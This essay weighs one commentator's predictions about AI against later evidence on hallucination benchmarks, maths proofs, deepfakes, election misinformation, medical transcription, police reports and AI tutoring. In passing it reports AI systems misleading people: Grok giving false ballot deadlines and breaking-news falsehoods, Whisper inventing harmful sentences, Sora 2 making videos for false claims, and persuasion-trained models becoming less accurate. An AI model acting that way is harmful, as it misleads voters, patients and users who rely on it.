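Newer models do better on factual questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult ones that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a score of 54, on a version of the benchmark from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

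Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, 68 percent, and would rank first on a leaderboard that counted only those. But it scores only 46, which means that about 22 percent of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it gets about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. For every hundred questions, it gives 9 fewer right answers than Fable and 17 fewer wrong ones.

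Hammond told Morris that chatbots had improved because they started looking things up on Wikipedia. That may well explain their better answers about Clooney's age, but it doesn't explain the gains on this benchmark, which measures recall.

OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion, with hallucination rates of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2 percent for its predecessor, but they are weaker evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that the company changed the rates to 2 and 9.4 percent and soon changed them back. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI had not even disclosed the number of questions used in the test.

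Supplying a model with facts helps with the narrower problem of keeping its sentences consistent with its sources. In 2024 Microsoft introduced a tool that compares a model's sentences with source documents and rewrites those that don't match. In the best cases only 0.1 to 1 percent of the mismatches remained, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination correction tool*, but overall accuracy did not improve. A sentence can match its source and still be wrong, as the Glenwood Springs rent shows. The two remedies complement each other, because a model with good documents still needs to recognize when they don't contain the answer.

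### Mathematics and reasoning

In July 2024 Hammond told The New York Times that chatbots have difficulty with math because "they were never designed to do it." *Why artificial intelligence often struggles with math* (2024), The Star's reprint of the article, reports that Khan Academy's AI tutor worked around this by sending many numerical problems to a calculator program, and that ChatGPT did the same with some large multiplications. This was Hammond's remedy applied to arithmetic, since the calculator supplied the fact and the model wrote the sentence.

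The next month, in CASMI's *OpenAI's Strawberry*, he wrote about a reasoning model that OpenAI was developing under that code name. He compared existing language models to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast thinking, and hoped for systems capable of slow, deliberate thinking. His example was the question of who was president when George Clooney was born. The first ChatGPT guessed badly, because little text connects Clooney's life to presidents. OpenAI then put together training examples from which later models learned to produce the birth date first and use it to reach John F. Kennedy. Hammond also called more training the wrong cure for factual errors that month, although his own example was an error that OpenAI had largely fixed that way.

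OpenAI released Strawberry as o1 that September (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*). Models of this type write out intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the text that determines the next. Kalai and colleagues report that when the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK," it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. In Hammond's terms, it supplied itself with the facts. Early reasoning models still had limits, and the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* noted that o1 struggled to multiply numbers of more than nine digits.

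Hammond's view of language models changed less than the models themselves did. In the fall of 2025, he told Morris that chatbots "aren't reasoning" and "just hold words together."

AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification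 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

If Hammond meant that language models could not do serious mathematics, he was wrong. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude could not have found one by repeating familiar text. He was right that nobody designed the first chatbots for mathematics, but this did not limit their successors.

He may have meant instead that the models don't think as people do. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, credits AI with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but questions whether it has a deep, humanlike understanding of language. A proof can't settle that question. But if he meant this, "aren't reasoning" can no longer be used to predict what the systems will be unable to do.

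Hammond's warning about fluent text still applies. Mathematicians could trust the Riemann proof so quickly because Lean had checked it, not because it read well. Lean rejects false steps after they are written, whereas Satyrn supplies facts in advance, but both approaches pair a language model with exact software. Hammond had recommended such combinations in 2024, when he told the Times it was foolish to want "the answer to AI to be one thing." Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean. No program can certify a biography of Philip Hammond, for example, so his son still has to check each one for mistakes himself.

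## Misinformation and everyday harms

In February 2024 OpenAI showed the first videos from Sora, a model that turns written descriptions into realistic video. Hammond told CNN, "The clarity of truth we thought we had with recorded photography and video is ..." In an ABC News story he said tools like Sora could make video storytelling easier but could also greatly increase misinformation and government propaganda. The same month he told The Washington Post, for an article about AI-made headshots, that people would soon be "surrounded by representations of the world which aren't real."

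Hammond was claiming both that fakes can deceive people and that they can weaken trust in genuine recordings, because anyone caught on camera can say the footage is fake. In *The AI election nightmare is just beginning*, Goldman (2024) reported an example of each effect from August 2024. Donald Trump shared images implying that Taylor Swift had endorsed him. Days earlier, he had falsely claimed that photos of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were AI-generated. Hammond referred to the damage to trust in the title of his note that month, "Trump's Deepfake Strategy: Eroding Truth with a World of Lies."

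### Do fakes deceive people?

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, tried to calm fears about the 2024 elections by pointing out that little AI-made political content had appeared so far. In *Meta's Nick Clegg Downplaying AI Election Fears*, Hammond compared him to officials early in the pandemic who said they weren't worried about exponential spread because they hadn't seen it yet. Hammond added that some political deepfakes had been "somewhat effective," but didn't name one.

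In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) had already argued against the assumption behind the pandemic comparison, that fakes spread like a virus once they exist. The internet was full of free misinformation before generative AI, yet the average user saw very little of it. A small, very active group consumed most of it, and they sought it out because they were strong partisans or distrusted institutions. They argued that more supply would not create more such people or give anyone more time to read.

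They doubted that better fakes would matter much either. Photoshop had long let people make convincing false images, and AI can improve reliable news too. People see so much more reliable news than misinformation that AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. As for fakes tailored to each recipient, earlier research on targeted political advertising had found small effects.

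They also drew on an argument by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the three writers of the "missing quadrant" essay, that the bottleneck is distributing misinformation, not producing it. Someone who can make a thousand fake videos for free still needs followers, paid advertising or a platform's recommendations to get people to watch them.

Kapoor and Narayanan later checked this against the 2024 elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-made presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive fakes cheaply without AI. So the flood that Hammond thought might be coming did not arrive that year. However, a list of known cases can't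 measure how many voters believed what they saw.

Production has become much easier since then. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, asked the model's successor, Sora 2, for videos advancing 20 false claims, and it made videos for 16. Five of the 20 claims had come from Russian disinformation operations. The test didn't measure whether the videos would convince anyone. A more serious problem for the bottleneck argument is that OpenAI released Sora 2 as an app that works much like TikTok, according to NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025). People could make a fake and find an audience for it in the same place, and they downloaded the app a million times in five days.

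Some of the most widely seen fakes don't depend on deception. AFP's *Trump deepfakes glorify himself, trash rivals* (2025) describes AI imagery that Trump posted as president, showing himself as a king, a fighter pilot and Superman. Few viewers would mistake these for real footage. Such images may still be bad for politics, but neither Hammond's warning about deception nor the rebuttals to it apply to them.

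AI can also change political opinions through conversation, without fake footage. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people. Tailoring arguments to each person made the models only slightly more persuasive, as Simon and colleagues would have predicted. Training and instructing the models to persuade had a much larger effect, but where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' statements less accurate.

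### Trust in real recordings

Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gets from calling real evidence fake. Simon and colleagues accept that it exists but deny that it depends on AI. Trump had questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before Sora. They think partisanship and existing trust in the speaker determine whether such a denial works.

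Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff, who shared CASMI's first paper award for a database of political deepfakes, worked with their colleague Natália Bueno to test whether politicians can regain support by calling true stories misinformation. In *The Liar's Dividend*, published in the American Political Science Review, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by a response they had invented for the politician. Calling the story misinformation won back some support when the report was in text, but was largely ineffective against video. It did not reduce trust in the media generally.

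That counts against Hammond's remark to CNN, because people in the experiments still treated video as strong evidence. But the researchers ran the experiments before realistic AI video was widely available, so the result may not hold now. Solomon Messing of New York University told NPR in 2025 that "we might be in the era where seeing is not believing." An opinion piece from AlgoSoc similarly describes the loss of trust as a deeper threat than disinformation. Both are informed guesses, and repeating the Schiffs' video experiment would provide better evidence.

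Hammond's advice to "be skeptical of everything we look at" could make this problem worse. Simon and colleagues cite research suggesting that alarming warnings reduce trust in accurate news. A politician can also dismiss a real video more easily when viewers doubt every video equally.

### When the chatbot is the source

Within hours of President Biden leaving the presidential race in July 2024, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, was giving users false information about state ballot deadlines. In a letter dated August 5, five secretaries of state asked Musk to fix the problem (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). Hammond responded with a note headed "Misinformation at Scale." X then had Grok direct people to Vote.gov before answering election questions (Fortune, 2024).

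This kind of error requires no intent to deceive. Simon and colleagues had set such errors aside because they saw no clear way for chatbots' unintentional mistakes to spread and become a serious risk to society. Grok provided one, because it could give the same wrong deadline to anyone on a large platform who asked.

People now also ask Grok whether other posts are true. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports an estimate of almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool, based on posts from March to September 2025. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) says Grok confidently spread falsehoods about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran. He adds that research suggests it may be right more often than wrong across many requests. It therefore does worst on breaking news, when people have the fewest other ways to check.

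Hammond had anticipated this in his reply to Clegg. He agreed with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that AI would mediate everything people do online, and asked how anyone would stop the systems' biases from skewing what people see.

### Invented words in medical notes

Many hospitals use speech-to-text software to record consultations. Hammond writes in *Recognizing the Risks of Speech-to-Text in Medicine and Acting on Them* that the software can match a sound to the wrong word or, when a patient pauses, guess at what comes next and add words nobody spoke. A summary based on the transcript can then repeat these errors or add new ones.

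The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a transcription error by OpenAI's Whisper. A speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter" and added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl. A second run produced a different made-up step, with an egg wash.

*Careless Whisper*, a peer-reviewed 2024 study by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, tested the 2023 version of Whisper on 13,140 short recordings. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38 percent of those inventions were harmful, such as references to violence. Inventions were more common in recordings with more silence, which supports Hammond's explanation.

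A 1 percent rate per recording can mean a much higher rate per consultation, because a consultation is much longer. If it consisted of 60 such segments, each with an independent 1 percent chance of containing invented text, the chance of at least one invention would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. The real figure could be well above or below this, since medical products add their own checks and most patients don't have aphasia.

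Hospitals rely on doctors to catch the errors. Hammond thinks this will fail because people get used to a system and stop checking it properly. He wants several systems to check one another and a human reviewer to have a substantive job. The company Nabla made review harder by erasing the original audio of medical visits, Fortune (2024) reported. Its Whisper-based tool had transcribed an estimated seven million visits, and a doctor who doubted a sentence had only memory to check it against.

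Since then, adoption has moved faster than checking. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, accept that AI scribes save clinicians effort and reduce burnout, but they argue that errors disproportionately affect some patients, including those with speech disorders or psychiatric illnesses. They call for audits modeled on how drugs are monitored after approval. Elsayed (2026), in *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, also concludes that deployment has outpaced understanding of the risks. The 1 percent figure is for a 2023 model, so a hospital can't use it to determine how often its current product invents text.

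### Police reports

According to the ACLU (2024), Draft One, a product of the body-camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from a video file that an officer chooses. A language model turns the transcript into a draft report. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the officer then fills in some blanks, edits the draft and submits it as the official account. Because the draft is based on audio, it leaves out whatever nobody said aloud, such as a suspect's gesture, unless the officer adds it.

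Hammond discussed the subject in a September 2024 note, "The Complex Promise and Perils of AI in Policing." Morris, in presenting his concerns, writes that an AI trained on past incident reports may learn and amplify the prejudices in them. That worry is reasonable for a system trained that way, but Draft One uses a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and old police reports were at most a tiny part of its training text. Transcription mistakes and plausible additions by the model seem to be more immediate dangers.

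Such mistakes matter because the report is often the only official record of an incident. Ferguson notes that it influences probable cause findings, pretrial detention, and plea offers. In September 2024 the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office in Seattle became the first in the country to announce that it would not accept AI-generated reports, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025). Fair and Just Prosecution also complains that outsiders cannot judge how accurate the drafts are without public test results.

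The case for using the tools anyway is that they save time, but experiments have not found that they do. In RTI's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a researcher who lectures to police executives recalled sharing their excitement that officers in understaffed departments might spend less time on paperwork. Adams and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, randomly assigned AI assistance in a department with 85 patrol officers and found no significant effect on writing time across 755 reports. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing* cites two randomized studies that also found no savings, although officers believed they were saving time. If officers take just as long because they correct the drafts carefully, the reports may at least be accurate, but nobody can tell without comparing them with the footage.

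### Sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren

In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys there had used AI to make nude images from ordinary photos of them, according to Encode. Hammond appears to have discussed this case the following April in *Pornographic Deepfakes in Schools*. He was angry that it had not occurred to the school to call the police, since making and distributing sexual images of children is already a crime. He wrote that nobody would respond to a stabbing by suspending the attacker for two days and telling pupils not to bring knives.

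Using the technology takes no skill. 404 Media reports that a boy at Radnor High School in Pennsylvania spent $250 on a subscription to an app from Apple's App Store and allegedly used it to put five classmates' faces onto nude bodies. The girls went to school the next morning, and some of the boy's friends defended him.

Estimates of how common sexual deepfakes are in schools vary with the question asked. Education Week (2024) reported that 40 percent of students knew of a deepfake of somebody connected with their school, but that figure includes fakes of any kind, such as jokes about teachers. In the same survey, Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel (2024) found that 15 percent knew of a sexual one. Stanford HAI, drawing on 52 interviews from mid-2024 to early 2025, says the prevalence in schools is unclear but apparently "not overwhelmingly high." These findings are compatible because many students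 can hear about a single incident.

Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 440,000 in the first half of 2025, according to AP's *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*. These figures cover far more than schools, and reports can rise because companies search harder as well as because people make more images.

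Hammond wanted the law to target the spread of the images, not the technology, because photo editing is everywhere and useful. The European Union has since gone further by banning AI "nudification" apps. The ban began to apply in December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Hammond is right that nobody could ban photo editing, but an app sold for undressing people in photos has little other use, and removing it from a store prevents some of the images from being made.

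### Losing the ability to reason

Hammond's greatest fear is that people who get effortless answers from AI search may gradually lose their ability to weigh information, which he described to Morris as "the worst thing imaginable." By his account, this could happen even if the system answered every question correctly.

Hammond had nevertheless defended ChatGPT in schools from the start. In January 2023, weeks after its release, he discussed it on Chicago television in an interview headlined "ChatGPT Can Be 'Exceptionally Great Tool for Education'," and in March he argued on the radio that schools should not ban it. He reconciles the two views by arguing that software could be designed to work like a professor, whose job, he says, is to teach students how to break a problem down, not to answer their questions. It could prompt students to dig deeper and offer several viewpoints on difficult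 issues.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practiced math with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without one. When they lost access, they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely removed that loss. The results support both Hammond's fear and his remedy, at least for one school subject over a short period.

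Three randomized trials reported in 2026 are harder to reconcile. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. On a bell curve, that would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The stronger students gained most. Google was testing its own product.

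*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a study in 18 Tennessee middle schools, found that Khan Academy's practice software produced small gains, which were similar with and without its AI tutor. Khan Academy designed the tutor to ask questions and give hints, much as Hammond recommends, but students seldom used it.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Hammond should worry most about this result, since the tutor was part of the course and students still did worse. Lower grades don't prove that the students reasoned less well, but they are what one would expect if students had let the tutor do the work.

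A teacher directed the work in the trial with the largest gain, so supervision may matter at least as much as the software. That is a guess, because there were only three trials and their settings were so different. None of them followed students for years, the time a skill would take to decline, and none tested Hammond's idea of presenting several viewpoints. Math problems usually have one right answer, so that idea needs a trial in a subject such as history.

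Hammond supports the use of AI despite his worries. In March 2024, a month after he told CNN that the clarity of recorded truth was gone, he published an op-ed in Crain's Chicago Business headlined "The City that Works needs to put AI to work," which urged Chicago to adopt the technology.
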